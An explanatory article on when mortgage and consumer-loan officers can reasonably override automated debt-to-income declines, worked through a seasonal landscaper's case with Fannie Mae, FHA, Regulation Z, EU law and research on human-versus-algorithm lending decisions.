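If the lender plans to sell the loan to Fannie Mae, it resubmits the corrected application to Desktop Underwriter. The debt-to-income ratio of 43.9 percent is within the program's maximum, and if the program approves the application, the only remaining obstacle is the lender's own 43 percent limit. The lender can make an exception to that limit without breaking Fannie Mae's rules.

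The program may instead return "Refer with Caution", which means that the number and severity of the risk factors together point to a higher risk of serious delinquency than Fannie Mae accepts. The lender cannot override this result and sell the loan as though the program had approved it. Fannie Mae's *B3-2-07, Refer with Caution Recommendations* (2023) sets out what the lender should do:

1. Check that the income, assets and debts in the system are accurate and complete.
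2. Look for information outside the submitted data that could have affected the result.
3. Update the application, if necessary, and resubmit it.
4. Check the credit report for errors, and investigate whether extenuating circumstances explain any serious past delinquencies.

If the result is still "Refer with Caution", the lender may underwrite the loan manually, provided Fannie Mae buys manually underwritten loans of that type. If the officer had first submitted the landscaper's income as $3,600, the opening check would have revealed the mistake, and the application might never have needed an underwriter's judgment.

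Errors in the credit report take longer to fix because the lender doesn't control the data. The underwriter should work with the credit bureau to correct them and then resubmit the loan. If there isn't time, Fannie Mae lets the lender underwrite manually and deliver the loan with the identifying code SFC 343. This option doesn't help with miscalculated income, which the lender can correct in minutes.

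Manual underwriting applies different limits from the software. With a debt-to-income ratio of 43.9 percent, the landscaper would need the credit score and reserves that Fannie Mae requires for any ratio above 36 percent. Fannie Mae's *B3-1-01, Comprehensive Risk Assessment* (2025) also requires the underwriter to weigh the borrower's equity, credit history, liquid reserves and reliable income, and the cumulative effect of the risks. A borrower with the same ratio who spends all their savings at closing could therefore be approved by the software but fail manual underwriting.

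The lender also takes on more risk. When it sells a loan to Fannie Mae, it promises that the loan meets the rules. Fannie Mae waives some of those promises for loans that meet certain conditions, but a loan with a "Refer with Caution" result isn't eligible for the waiver covering eligibility and underwriting. If the underwriter miscalculated the landscaper's income, the lender would still be responsible for the mistake.

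In 2019, Banker & Tradesman reported that many smaller institutions refused to underwrite FHA loans manually because the resulting mortgages were harder to sell. One Massachusetts bank did no manual underwriting, and another put about 99 percent of its loans through automated systems. At a lender that won't underwrite manually, a referral is in practice a decline, and the landscaper would do better to apply elsewhere than to contest it.

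### Manual underwriting for FHA loans

FHA's scorecard, TOTAL, returns either "Accept" or "Refer". According to HUD's *TOTAL Scorecard*, a lender may not accept or deny an application solely on TOTAL's assessment. It isn't obvious how a lender that refuses all manual underwriting can comply with that rule. Only a Direct Endorsement underwriter, who may approve loans for FHA insurance on the lender's behalf, may underwrite a "Refer" by hand.

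According to FHA training slides, lenders must also manually underwrite an application that TOTAL has accepted if it contains relevant information that TOTAL cannot evaluate, or if business income has fallen by more than 20 percent over the period under review. The self-employed fisher whose income fell from $70,000 to $50,000, a drop of almost 29 percent, would therefore get a manual review even if TOTAL had accepted the application.

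In a manual review, the underwriter looks first at payment history on housing, then instalment debts, then credit cards. FHA treats the history as acceptable if the borrower has had no housing or instalment payment 30 days late in the last 12 months and no more than two in the last 24, and has no serious recent delinquency on credit cards. A seasonal landscaper who pays rent a month late every February would fail the 12-month test in June. The underwriter would then have to determine and document whether the cause was disregard for the debt, an inability to manage it or circumstances beyond the borrower's control.

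FHA calculates seasonal income differently from Fannie Mae. Under FHA's handbook, lenders average the previous two full years, so the landscaper's monthly income is $4,800 at any time of year. The total ratio of 41.7 percent is within FHA's basic limit, but the $1,500 housing payment is 31.25 percent of income, just over the 31 percent limit. A borrower with a credit score below 580 cannot exceed either basic limit, so with a score that low, the landscaper would need to bring the payment down to $1,488.

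With a score of at least 580, the landscaper could keep the $1,500 payment by documenting one compensating factor. HUD defines these factors narrowly:

- **Reserves.** The borrower must have at least three monthly mortgage payments left after closing on a one- or two-unit home. For the landscaper this is $4,500, so closing could use up no more than $1,500 of the $6,000 saved by the end of June.
- **A small increase in housing costs.** The new payment may exceed the current one by no more than $100 or 5 percent, whichever is less, and the borrower must have paid on time in the past year, with at most one payment 30 days late. The landscaper would qualify with a current rent of about $1,429 or more.
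- **Residual income.** The money left after taxes, debts and housing costs must meet a minimum for the size of the household and the region.

The highest tier requires two factors. One can be significant income that the lender left out of the ratio, including seasonal pay, if the borrower has received it for at least a year and it is likely to continue. If the landscaper had taken a winter job at a ski resort more than a year earlier, the pay history might be too short for the job to count as qualifying income, but the pay could still count as one of the two factors.

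FHA has another tier for borrowers with no discretionary debt, who may spend up to 40 percent of income on housing if their total ratio is also no more than 40 percent. Lower notes that this tier also requires a score of 580. HUD added it while finalising its manual underwriting standards, in response to comments about borrowers with high housing costs but little other debt. The landscaper, who pays $500 a month on other debts, doesn't qualify.

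An underwriter who approves a loan under one of these tiers is applying FHA's written rules, not making a policy exception, because the compensating factor raises the basic ratio limit. If the landscaper had only one factor and a housing payment of 38 percent of income, one point over that tier's limit, no one at the lender could approve the loan for FHA insurance. The US Department of Agriculture's loan guarantees similarly allow some flexibility in the ratios when valid compensating factors are present, according to its *Ratio Analysis* (2016).

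Lenders may add their own checks. For example, the procedure in Union Home Mortgage's *FHA Manual Underwriting Job Aid* (2025) includes a second-level review. This takes time, but it keeps a sympathetic underwriter from approving a loan alone.

### The ability-to-repay rule

A lender that keeps its mortgages can ignore the limits of Fannie Mae and FHA, but not the federal ability-to-repay rule in Regulation Z, 12 CFR 1026.43. The lender cannot count the value of the home when it judges whether the borrower can repay. A large down payment therefore cannot make up for an income that doesn't cover the payments, even if the loan would be safe for the lender.

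Under the CFPB's official commentary on the rule, a lender may reasonably find that a borrower can repay even if the income is seasonal or irregular. In its example, the borrower receives no income in some months, but the annual income divided equally across 12 months is enough for the monthly payments. The rule would therefore allow a lender to approve the landscaper at 43.9 percent if the rest of the application supports it.

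An override cannot replace verification, though. Suppose the landscaper also clears snow for cash and says it brings in $1,000 a month for four months each winter. Spread over the year, that would add $333 to the monthly qualifying income and lower the June ratio to 40.9 percent. Even if the officer knows the landscaper is telling the truth, the lender cannot rely on this income without third-party records. A borrower can sue over a violation of the rule or raise it as a defence if the lender forecloses.

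For a qualified mortgage, the lender also needs written policies on how it considers income, debts and the debt-to-income ratio, and must keep evidence of how it applied them. Under the official commentary, the lender may make exceptions that those policies describe. An exception for seasonal workers is therefore safer if the lender has written down its terms before the landscaper applies.

The CFPB has since asked for comments on its mortgage rules, in response to an executive order of 13 March 2026 that directs it to consider tailoring the ability-to-repay requirements. The order doesn't itself amend existing rules, according to the law firm Cooley's *Executive Order Seeks to Expand Access to Mortgage Credit*. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Requests Information on Promoting Access to Mortgage Credit* gives the deadline for comments as 10 August. Loan officers have to work with the current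 rule until the CFPB adopts a new one.

### The applicant's right to a human review

In the European Union, many borrowers can now require someone at the lender to review a decline. Directive 2023/2225 on consumer credit has applied since 20 November 2026, through national laws. Under Article 18, a consumer can request human intervention if the lender's assessment of creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data. The consumer can then obtain a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing, express a point of view, and request a review of the assessment and the lending decision. A lender that rejects an application must tell the consumer about this right and how to contest the decision.

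Suppose the landscaper lived in the EU and applied in June for a €15,000 loan to buy a family car, and the lender's software made the same mistake with the year-to-date pay. The explanation should show the income figure, and the landscaper could point out the winter break and ask for a review. A reviewer who corrected the income might approve the loan, but wouldn't have to. Article 18 also requires lenders to grant credit only if the assessment indicates that the consumer is likely to meet the obligations, so the reviewer needs grounds for a different assessment and cannot approve the loan despite a negative one.

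The directive doesn't cover mortgages, so a European landscaper buying a home would rely mainly on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. A lender may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the law authorises them or if the applicant explicitly consents. When the lender relies on contract or consent, the applicant has the right to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

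The word "solely" left a gap, because a credit agency could argue that it only calculated a score, while the lender could argue that its staff made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a large German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied their score. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract.

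That judgment concerned a credit score, but its reasoning probably applies to some DTI flags too. If an underwriter declines every flagged application without examining it, the flag is effectively the decision, even if a person signs the letter. An underwriter who checks the income and can reach a different result is probably making the decision themselves. This distinction matters much less under the consumer credit directive, because its right to human intervention applies whenever the assessment involves automated processing, even if a person takes part.

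The EU's AI Act will add duties for lenders and for the companies that build their systems. It classes AI systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit scores as high-risk, with an exception for fraud detection. Developers must design these systems so that human overseers can understand the systems' limits, avoid trusting the output too much, and disregard or reverse a result. Lenders must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must also ensure that the input data they control are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. This should discourage them from giving a model three months of a seasonal worker's pay as if it were typical of the year.

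These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027. Even then, they may not apply to the landscaper's flag. The act's definition of AI isn't meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people, and a program that divides debt by income and compares the answer with 43 percent does little more than that. The GDPR and the consumer credit directive don't exclude such software, because even a simple calculation is automated processing.

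US applicants have a right to reasons but no general right to a human review. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it declines, it must give specific reasons or explain how to request them. The reasons on the regulation's sample form include "excessive obligations in relation to income" and "temporary or irregular employment". If the landscaper receives either reason, he or she should ask how the lender calculated the monthly income, but the lender doesn't have to reconsider. The Fair Credit Reporting Act lets people dispute errors in their credit files, but this doesn't help if the lender miscalculated the income. For FHA loans, HUD requires an underwriter to assess a referred application whether or not the applicant asks.

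## When an override is reasonable

An underwriter with authority to exceed the lender's limit may approve or decline the landscaper at 43.9 percent. Whether approval is reasonable depends on what the underwriter knows that is missing from the system's data, and how much that knowledge should change the estimated risk.

### Meehl's broken leg

Psychologists debated whether experts should overrule formulas long before lenders automated underwriting. Paul Meehl's *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) compared predictions made by formula with the informal judgment of experts, and found that the formulas usually did at least as well. But Meehl allowed for exceptions. Suppose a formula gives a high probability that a man will go to the cinema tonight, and then his doctor mentions that he has just broken his leg. Anyone sensible would then disregard the formula, which has no term for broken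 legs because they are too rare to appear in its data.

A loan officer who sets aside a group's default rate still needs some estimate of the applicant's risk, and usually takes it from memories of a much smaller group. This is a problem for an argument made by the psychologist Gordon Allport, that each person is unique, so if 80 percent of a group reoffend, it doesn't follow that a particular member has an 80 percent chance of doing so. By that reasoning, an officer could override any decline.

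The evidence since 1954 has mostly favoured formulas over informal judgment. Pollock, in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, quotes Meehl's 1996 preface, which cites a review of 136 studies from many fields. Informal judgment did better in at most 5 percent of them. *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), an assessment of Meehl's work, describes his analysis of clinical reasoning as even-handed, though.

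In *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl warned that experts who are free to depart from a formula see too many broken-leg exceptions, so their wrong changes outnumber their right ones. They thought experts might do better if they overrode less often, but nobody had tested this properly.

A seasonal layoff is weaker grounds for an override than the broken leg in Meehl's example. A man in a cast is almost sure to stay at home, whereas layoffs are common and their effect on repayment is uncertain. An officer who wants to override a decline because of a seasonal layoff therefore needs a fuller argument than Meehl's doctor did.

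### The argument and its arithmetic

It is reasonable to approve an application that the system declined if all of the following are true:

1. The officer knows a fact that the system lacks.
2. The officer has verified the fact.
3. The fact bears on repayment.
4. The system has not already captured the fact through other data.
5. The officer would act on the same fact for any applicant.
6. The expected gain from the loan exceeds the expected loss.

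The comparison of gain and loss is a calculation, and the other premises determine what the officer may put into it. If *p* is the probability of default, the lender expects to come out ahead when (1 − *p*) × gain is greater than *p* × loss. Rearranged, this gives the break-even rule:

Approve if *p* < gain ÷ (gain + loss)

Suppose the lender would earn $6,000 if the borrower repays and lose $54,000 if the borrower defaults. The limit on the default rate is $6,000 ÷ ($6,000 + $54,000), or 10 percent. At that rate, nine repaid loans earn the $54,000 that one default loses.

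Suppose the lender's model gives an applicant a 12 percent chance of default. Of 10,000 such applicants, 1,200 would default and 8,800 would repay. The officer then learns a fact about the applicant that is true of 60 percent of those who would repay and 30 percent of those who would default. That is 5,280 repayers and 360 defaulters, so the default rate among them is 360 ÷ 5,640, or 6.4 percent, and the officer should approve the loan. If the fact were true of 54 percent of the defaulters instead, it would describe 648 of them, and the default rate would be 10.9 percent. The officer should then decline, even though the fact is true and counts in the applicant's favour.

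| How common the fact is among defaulters, relative to repayers | Default probability | Expected result per loan |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 times | 6.4% | +$2,170 |
| 0.7 times | 8.7% | +$770 |
| 0.8 times | 9.8% | +$100 |
| 0.9 times | 10.9% | −$560 |
| Equally common | 12.0% | −$1,200 |

The dividing line is at about 0.81. Many facts that sound reassuring in an interview are probably weaker than that.

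Often nobody at the lender knows how common a given fact is among defaulters, so an officer's guess of 0.5 may deserve little trust. But an override makes sense only if the officer has some estimate of this, and a rough range is often enough. If the officer's range is 0.8 to 1, the right decision is almost certainly to decline. For facts that come up often, such as savings after closing, the lender can check its own past loans.

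The result also depends on the gain and loss. With a loss of $34,000, the limit rises to 15 percent, and the 12 percent applicant passes without any new fact. With a loss of $94,000, it falls to 6 percent, and even the strongest fact in the table isn't enough. Officers should therefore use the lender's standard figures, because an officer who chooses them case by case can justify nearly any decision.

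A more serious problem with the rule is that it counts only the lender's money. If a large down payment cut the lender's loss to $6,000, the limit would be 50 percent, and the lender could profitably approve borrowers almost as likely to default as to repay. Those borrowers could lose their homes and their down payments. The federal ability-to-repay rule bars lenders from using this reasoning for mortgages. An override must at least break even for the lender, and the borrower must also be able to pay.

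Using the same figures, suppose an officer overrides the declines of many applicants who appear to have a 12 percent chance of default. For some, the fact behind the override lowers that chance to 6.4 percent, and for the rest it stays at 12 percent. Each good override gains $2,170 on average and each mistaken one loses $1,200, so the officer needs to be right only about 36 percent of the time to break even. But if the mistaken approvals go to people with a 20 percent chance of default, perhaps because they tell the most persuasive stories, each one loses $6,000 and the officer must be right 73 percent of the time.

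### What the officer adds to the system's data

A lender has reason to listen to a loan officer even when the model predicts default better overall, because the officer can still know something useful. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a test for such knowledge. The test pairs cases whose recorded data are nearly identical and swaps the experts' predictions within the pairs. If the real predictions fit the outcomes better than the swapped ones, the experts must be using something outside the recorded data.

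In a test of emergency doctors' decisions about whether to admit patients with gastrointestinal bleeding, the doctors appeared to use information that a standard screening tool lacked, although the tool was arguably more accurate. This supports collecting what loan officers know. It doesn't show that officers should make the final decision, because the lender could instead add the missing information to the model's data.

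Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested whether experts use extra information well. They asked 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays from 324 patient records at Stanford. Sometimes the radiologists also saw an AI system's estimate of the probability of disease, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI had used only the X-ray, so the history added information, much as knowing about a winter layoff adds information to a calculation based only on a monthly average. The researchers modelled the decision to treat using a threshold that depends on the harm from each kind of mistake, as in the break-even rule.

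The clinical history brought the radiologists' estimates 4.0 percent closer to the standard, which was the pooled opinion of five chest specialists. Seeing the AI's estimates moved the radiologists' own estimates 18.3 percent closer to the AI's but produced no average improvement, even though the AI alone was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. The radiologists did better with the AI's estimates when the AI gave a disease a very low probability, and worse when its estimate was uncertain.

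An ideal combination of the radiologist's assessment and the AI's would have been more accurate than 86 percent of the radiologists. In the best-fitting model, the radiologists gave their own assessment an estimated weight of 0.88 and the AI's evidence only 0.26, where 1 is the correct weight. They also treated the AI's estimate as independent of their own reading, although both came largely from the same X-ray. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) found in a separate experiment that participants also gave AI advice too little weight.

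These results give officers some support because context improved judgment, but they probably overstate the benefit. The specialists who set the standard had also read the clinical histories, so some of the gain may reflect agreement among people who had read the same notes. The histories were also genuine records that the researchers handed out at random, whereas a loan officer hears the context from an applicant who wants the loan, usually after the system has declined it.

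Treating overlapping evidence as independent, as the radiologists did, is the larger danger in lending. An officer may want to override a model's decline because the applicant has never missed a payment. But the model has already used payment history, the main thing in the credit file, to estimate a 12 percent risk of default. Perhaps a clean history is half as common among defaulters as among repayers in general, but 0.9 times as common when the two groups have the same score. An officer who uses the first ratio lowers the risk to 6.4 percent and approves the loan, when the correct estimate is 10.9 percent.

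*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) explains the problem mathematically. It defines the value of an AI's information to a person as the value of what the two know together, minus the value of what the person already knew. If the person mistakes shared evidence for independent evidence, the resulting errors can outweigh that value. In the model, people whose information overlaps little with the AI's always gain from its help. With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes their decisions worse, and with high overlap it is better to let either the person or the AI decide alone.

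An officer contributes only the value that their information adds to the system's data, which is nothing if they repeat what is already in the file. An officer can check for this by writing down the new fact and then seeing whether the system has a field for it, or for something that usually goes with it. For example, a model with no field for seasonal work may still include bank balances that fall every winter.

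Agarwal and colleagues concluded that it was usually best to give a case to either the radiologist or the AI, and rarely to a radiologist who could see the AI's estimate. A lender can't copy that division exactly, because an override starts from the system's result, but it can ask the officer to record the applicant's circumstances before running the system.

Overlap matters much less when a fixed limit caused the decline. A 43 percent limit doesn't account for savings or payment history, so an officer who cites them isn't counting them twice. A credit manager would reply that the lender chose the limit knowing that some borrowers above it have savings. That is a good reason to require more than ordinary savings before granting an exception.

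### Verification, relevance and consistency

Any declined applicant can say that next season looks busy, and those who will default are about as likely to say it as those who will repay, so the statement leaves the estimate at 12 percent. A signed contract for the season's work is stronger evidence because it is harder to produce without the work. Some of what officers learn in conversation is true but impossible to document, and requiring verification excludes it. Officers can still use conversation to learn which document to ask for.

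Relevance is harder to judge, because people can find a way to connect almost any fact to repayment. An officer may reason that the landscaper's good reviews mean loyal customers, and therefore steady work and steady payments. A stricter test is to ask which payment the fact would help to cover. Savings can cover the February payment. Good reviews help only if they bring in paid work, which the tax returns should already show. The officer can also ask whether the opposite fact would have counted against the applicant. Good reviews shouldn't lead to an approval if poor reviews wouldn't have led to a decline.

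Asking whether the officer would act on the same fact for any applicant is a useful check on favouritism, even though no two applications are alike. An officer who can't describe the ground for an approval without describing the person is probably responding to the person. Equal treatment is also a legal duty. A lender that keeps granting the same exception should probably write it into its policy, so that officers no longer need an override for it.

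### The landscaper's case

The officer knows that the landscaper exceeds the limit only because of the application date. The ratio over the last 12 months is 41.7 percent, and by August the lender would approve the same landscaper under its own rule. The system has only the prescribed average, so it doesn't account for the monthly pattern. W-2 forms and payslips verify the pay that would cover the mortgage. An officer could apply the same reasoning to any seasonal worker with two steady seasons and a 12-month ratio within the limit.

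Suppose the model estimates the landscaper's chance of default at 7.6 percent, the Ginnie Mae figure for DTIs of 35 to 45 percent. If the lender gains $6,000 when the loan is repaid and loses $54,000 when it defaults, its expected gain is $1,440. Exceeding the DTI limit by 0.9 points raises the chance of default by about 0.1 percentage points, which reduces the expected gain by less than $100.

The landscaper's cash matters far more. If the down payment and closing costs use up the $6,000 saved by June, the household will be $5,200 short by the end of March. The JPMorgan Chase Institute's comparison suggests that an empty account could raise the risk of default several times over. Even if the landscaper's risk only doubled, to 15.2 percent, the expected gain of $1,440 would become an expected loss of $3,120.

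The underwriter should therefore approve the exception if the money for closing comes from elsewhere and the $6,000 stays in the account. If closing would empty the account, the underwriter should refuse. Even with the $6,000, the household reaches April with only $800, which is uncomfortable. But the system approves the colleague who earns the same amount in equal payments and also has $800 left at the end of the year. Another $5,000 in savings would cover a season that ends a month early and make the decision easy.

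### A smaller loan or seasonal payments

The lender could avoid the exception by reducing the mortgage payment by $39 a month, which means lending about $6,200 less at 6.5 percent interest over 30 years. This works well if the landscaper finds a cheaper house or the seller lowers the price. But if the landscaper makes up the difference in cash, the larger down payment will use up everything saved by June. The loan will then meet the ratio limit, but the household will run out of money in February. In that case, granting the exception would be safer.

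The lender could also match the payments to the season. The landscaper would pay $2,250 a month from April to November and nothing from December to March, for the same $18,000 a year as twelve payments of $1,500. In a normal season, the household would end November with $10,000 instead of $16,000, and would need $9,200 to reach April instead of $15,200. It would have $800 left under either schedule, but with seasonal payments it would have to set aside $6,000 less for the winter.

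Seasonal payments would also help somewhat if closing emptied the account in June. By the end of March, the household would have paid $2,250 less than with equal payments, so it would be $2,950 short instead of $5,200.

This payment schedule would not help the household through a short season. If work stopped at the end of October, the landscaper would still owe $2,250 in November. The account would run out in January, a month earlier than with equal payments, and the household would be $5,000 short by the end of March either way. The lender would have received the full year's mortgage payments by then, so in a bad year the schedule protects the lender better than the borrower.

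Mortgages also raise a legal problem, because a qualified mortgage must have regular payments that are substantially equal. A loan with no winter payments would probably lose the legal presumption that the borrower can repay, and it would be hard to sell. The landscaper can get nearly the same effect from an ordinary mortgage by moving $750 into a separate account in each of the eight working months. That adds up to $6,000, which covers the four winter payments. Seasonal schedules are more practical for car and personal loans.

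### Harder cases

The ski instructor with one winter's earnings has a good reference but not the two-year history that Fannie Mae requires. Its general employment standard allows positive factors to offset a shorter work history, but the minimum for seasonal pay still applies. *II.A.4.c. Income Requirements (TOTAL)* (2015) sets FHA's standard at two years in the same line of work, so an instructor who taught at another resort the previous winter might qualify.

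When a borrower is in a true first season, the officer has no evidence to counter the system's result and should not override the decline. Even a signed contract for next winter would cover only one season of a 30-year mortgage. A two-year car loan is a closer call, because the contract would cover one of its two seasons.

**Falling seasonal income.** Another landscaper earned $57,600 three years ago, $50,400 two years ago and $43,200 last year, and has monthly debt payments of $1,600. In March, before the season starts, income averaged over the last two years is $3,900 a month, so the debt-to-income ratio is 41.0 percent and the application passes. On last year's pay alone, the ratio is 44.4 percent. If pay falls by the same amount again this year, the ratio will be 53.3 percent.

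Here the officer has a reason to be stricter than the formula. Under its 2024 rules for variable income, Fannie Mae told lenders to average pay that was stable or rising, to use the lower current figure if pay had fallen and then stabilised, and to investigate further if it was still falling. FHA's handbook required lenders to use the current year's figure for overtime and bonuses after a drop of 20 percent or more. Last year's drop was 14 percent, below FHA's threshold, and neither rule covers seasonal wages, but the same reasoning applies.

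The officer should find out why the pay fell. If the firm has been losing contracts, last year's $3,600 is the most the officer should count, and the application should fail. If the landscaper missed work through a documented illness and has since returned to full hours, the average is reasonable and may be too low.

**A resort short of snow.** Suppose the ski instructor now has two good winters on file and applies in January of a third, but the resort hasn't opened because there is no snow. The software may well approve the loan because it averages past earnings. This is close to a real broken-leg case, since the officer can confirm the closure with one phone call and it clearly reduces this winter's pay. The closure is a good reason to doubt that the income will continue, so the officer should check whether it will before approving the loan.

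A year later, the instructor's record includes the poor winter. She earned $24,000 in the earlier year and $15,000 in the bad one, an average of $1,625 a month. The officer would like to leave out the bad year and use $2,000. Pennymac notes that lenders may exclude certain documented, non-recurring gaps in bonus, commission, overtime and tip income, but Fannie Mae's seasonal rule contains no such exclusion, and poor snow does recur. If ten years of tax returns show two such winters, the long-run average is $1,850 a month. This higher average is a fair argument for a small exception, unless both poor winters were recent, in which case it is probably too generous.

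A local bank has a further reason for caution, because a winter without snow hurts the instructor, the lift operators and the restaurants at once, and may lower house prices too. The break-even rule treats each loan separately, so it doesn't account for the risk that twenty similar loans approved by override will default in the same month.

**An employer who will not confirm rehiring.** Some employers never put promises about future work in writing, so their refusal is weak evidence about the borrower. *Secondary Employment Income (Second Job and Multiple Jobs) and Seasonal Income* (2014), an older part of Fannie Mae's guide, required lenders to confirm with the employer that rehiring was reasonably likely. The current rule has dropped that general requirement. FHA's handbook still made likely rehiring a condition in 2015, but a worker whom the same firm has rehired eight years in a row has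 strong evidence of it without a letter.

If the employer says the job is ending, an override is not reasonable unless the borrower has another job lined up, however many past seasons they have worked. Under the old federal standard in CFPB (2020), lenders could not assume that income would continue after an employer had said the job was likely to end, and that rule is still sensible.

*Union Employment Requirements*, a mortgage lender's guide, describes a Freddie Mac option that lets a union verify that a worker is in a seasonal layoff and expects to return. A letter from a firm owned by the borrower's brother is weaker evidence, and in March 2026 Fannie Mae added requirements for borrowers who work for relatives.

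**Undocumented cash tips.** A waiter at a summer resort says tips bring in $500 a month on top of wages, and the officer, who eats there, believes it. For a mortgage, the lender can't count the tips, just as it couldn't count the landscaper's cash from clearing snow. But if the waiter has saved some of them, the officer can verify the savings with a bank statement and rely on them as a reserve. The waiter can also report the tips on future tax returns and apply again once the history is long enough. If the waiter has no savings or records, the officer should decline the loan, because tips that have been spent leave nothing extra for the winter.

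**A borrower the officer knows.** An officer has lived next door to an applicant for fifteen years and has seen the family get through bad winters without missing a bill. This may be better evidence of character than anything in the file. But a stranger with the same record could not show it to this officer, so the officer could not use this kind of evidence for every applicant. The officer also likes the neighbour, and would probably find it hard to report something unfavourable.

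The officer should hand the application to a colleague, disclose the friendship, and pass on only what the neighbour can document, such as fifteen years of utility payments. If the colleague would decline a stranger with the same documents, they should also decline the neighbour.

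## Whether loan officers' overrides improve lending decisions

To find out how often officers are right to override a recommendation, researchers have compared lending decisions made by people and by software, or given some lenders more freedom than others to depart from the recommendation. In the largest experiment, software that replaced underwriters made more profitable loans than they did. Officers who could see the software's recommendation and depart from it did better in some settings, mainly when they knew something missing from its data. They did worse when they had a tie to the borrower, a target to meet or too many applications to get through.

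None of these studies examines borrowers with seasonal income separately, and there appears to be no published study that does. The closest evidence concerns borrowers with high debt-to-income ratios, sparse records or complicated finances.

### Replacing underwriters with software

In 2013, a top-ten American car lender introduced software that could approve and price loans without an underwriter. The lender randomly assigned each application to the software or a human underwriter with equal probability. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) compares the two using the roughly 140,000 loans that resulted from about 2 million applications from 4,000 dealerships.

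The underwriters' loans had a profitability of 26.4 percent, and the software's loans were 2.7 percentage points (10.2 percent) more profitable. The software's loans also had a default rate 1.6 percentage points (6.8 percent) lower, even though their interest rates were 0.44 percentage points higher.

About two-fifths of the loans were still running when Jansen and colleagues measured them, so the researchers projected the remaining defaults from older loans and estimated what the lender would recover. These projections don't explain the result, because the software's advantage was 2.8 points among the roughly 82,000 loans that had already ended. In *Rise of the Machines*, a discussion of an earlier draft, Indarte (2021) raised a problem that is harder to dismiss. The researchers had no data on rejected applicants, which would have helped to show that the random assignment worked.

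The experiment's main limitation as evidence about overrides is that it compared underwriters with software. The underwriters handled whole applications themselves, both simple and difficult. An underwriter who accepts most of the software's results and reverses a few might do better than either alone, or might reverse the wrong ones.

Even so, the results for high-DTI borrowers are discouraging. *Rise of the Machines* reports that people and software performed about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but the software's advantage in profitability was 1.3 points in the quarter of loans with the lowest DTIs and 3.6 points in the quarter with the highest. The software's advantage was larger on difficult cases, although Jansen and colleagues had considered that people might do better on them because people can take in more nuanced information.

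A change in FHA policy provides evidence on mortgages. From April 2013, the FHA required manual underwriting for every borrower with a credit score below 620 and a DTI above 43 percent, the same DTI limit that the landscaper's lender uses. In August 2016, it began to let its TOTAL scorecard approve these borrowers directly. *Algorithmic Underwriting in High Risk Mortgage Markets* (Gao, Yi and Zhang, 2024) compared the 12 months before the change with the 12 months after, using borrowers with higher scores, whom the change did not affect, as a control group.

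Before the change, 8 to 9 percent of loans to low-score borrowers had a DTI above 43 percent, and five months after it, nearly 37 percent did. Some of these borrowers would have taken a smaller loan under the old rule, but the number of loans to low-score borrowers also rose by 10.3 percent.

About 5.9 percent of loans in the study fell 90 days behind within two years. The researchers detected no increase in this rate above or below the 43 percent line, even where unemployment rose most. If underwriters had been keeping out many borrowers who would have defaulted, the rate should have risen once lenders could do without underwriters.

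In a later draft, Gao and colleagues estimate that the new loans still raised the average delinquency rate, because borrowers with high DTIs made up more of the total. They put the increase at about a tenth of a percentage point, or 1.61 percent of the 5.9 percent base rate. The FHA could cover the cost by raising its annual insurance premium by 0.0182 percentage points, which lower-risk borrowers would also pay.

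Fear of liability, as well as poor judgment, could explain why underwriters had approved so few of these loans. The FHA can hold a lender liable for mistakes it finds after a default, so an underwriter who approved a risky borrower by hand exposed the employer to that liability. An approval from the FHA's own scorecard feels safer. The researchers expected banks to worry more about regulators than other lenders do, and consistent with this explanation, lending to low-score borrowers rose by 16 percent at banks and 11 percent at other lenders.

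Underwriters also faced tighter limits on approvals than the scorecard did. Loans with a DTI of 54 percent grew about fivefold after the change, but HUD's limits for manual underwriting stop at 50 percent, so an underwriter ordinarily had no authority to approve those loans, however good the borrower looked. The study therefore compares two sets of rules as well as two kinds of decision-maker. *Algorithmic Underwriting in High Risk Mortgage Markets* (Wallace 2024), a discussion of the study, raises the related difficulty of separating the scorecard's effect from the effects of the policy and other market changes.

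*Manual Underwriting for Higher-Risk FHA Loans* (Brooks, 2019) reported in March 2019 that the FHA again required lenders to manually underwrite applicants with low credit scores and high debt-to-income ratios. Gao and colleagues describe this as a partial return to manual underwriting that covered some of these borrowers and had little effect on loan volume.

They also mention that an underwriter may be more flexible than an algorithm about unconventional income, but they did not test this. Their results would look the same even if manual review had helped seasonal workers while holding back the average applicant.

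### Where discretion helped

The case that loan officers know more than the model used to be stronger. A researcher writing for the World Economic Forum (2014) argued that the officers at one lender were valuable despite their biases, even though its automated model used more than 700 data points on each borrower. The article called lending "one area where man can still beat the machines". Newer models use far more data, and more recent experiments find a narrower role for people.

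One of these experiments concerned trade credit, in which a supplier lets a business customer pay later. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) worked with 428 suppliers that were already using scores and recommended credit limits from a machine-learning model. The researchers gave a randomly chosen half of the suppliers an on-screen slider to raise or lower a customer's limit based on their own expertise and private information.

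Suppliers with the slider departed further from the model, and their customers' later payments and credit scores improved more than those of the control group's customers. But the slider detectably improved credit risk only for private firms that had neither public financial statements nor social media accounts. When suppliers competed hard for a customer, those with the slider ended up with worse credit risk but gained more in later orders. They may have knowingly accepted more risk to win sales, which a model trained only to predict late payment would not recommend.

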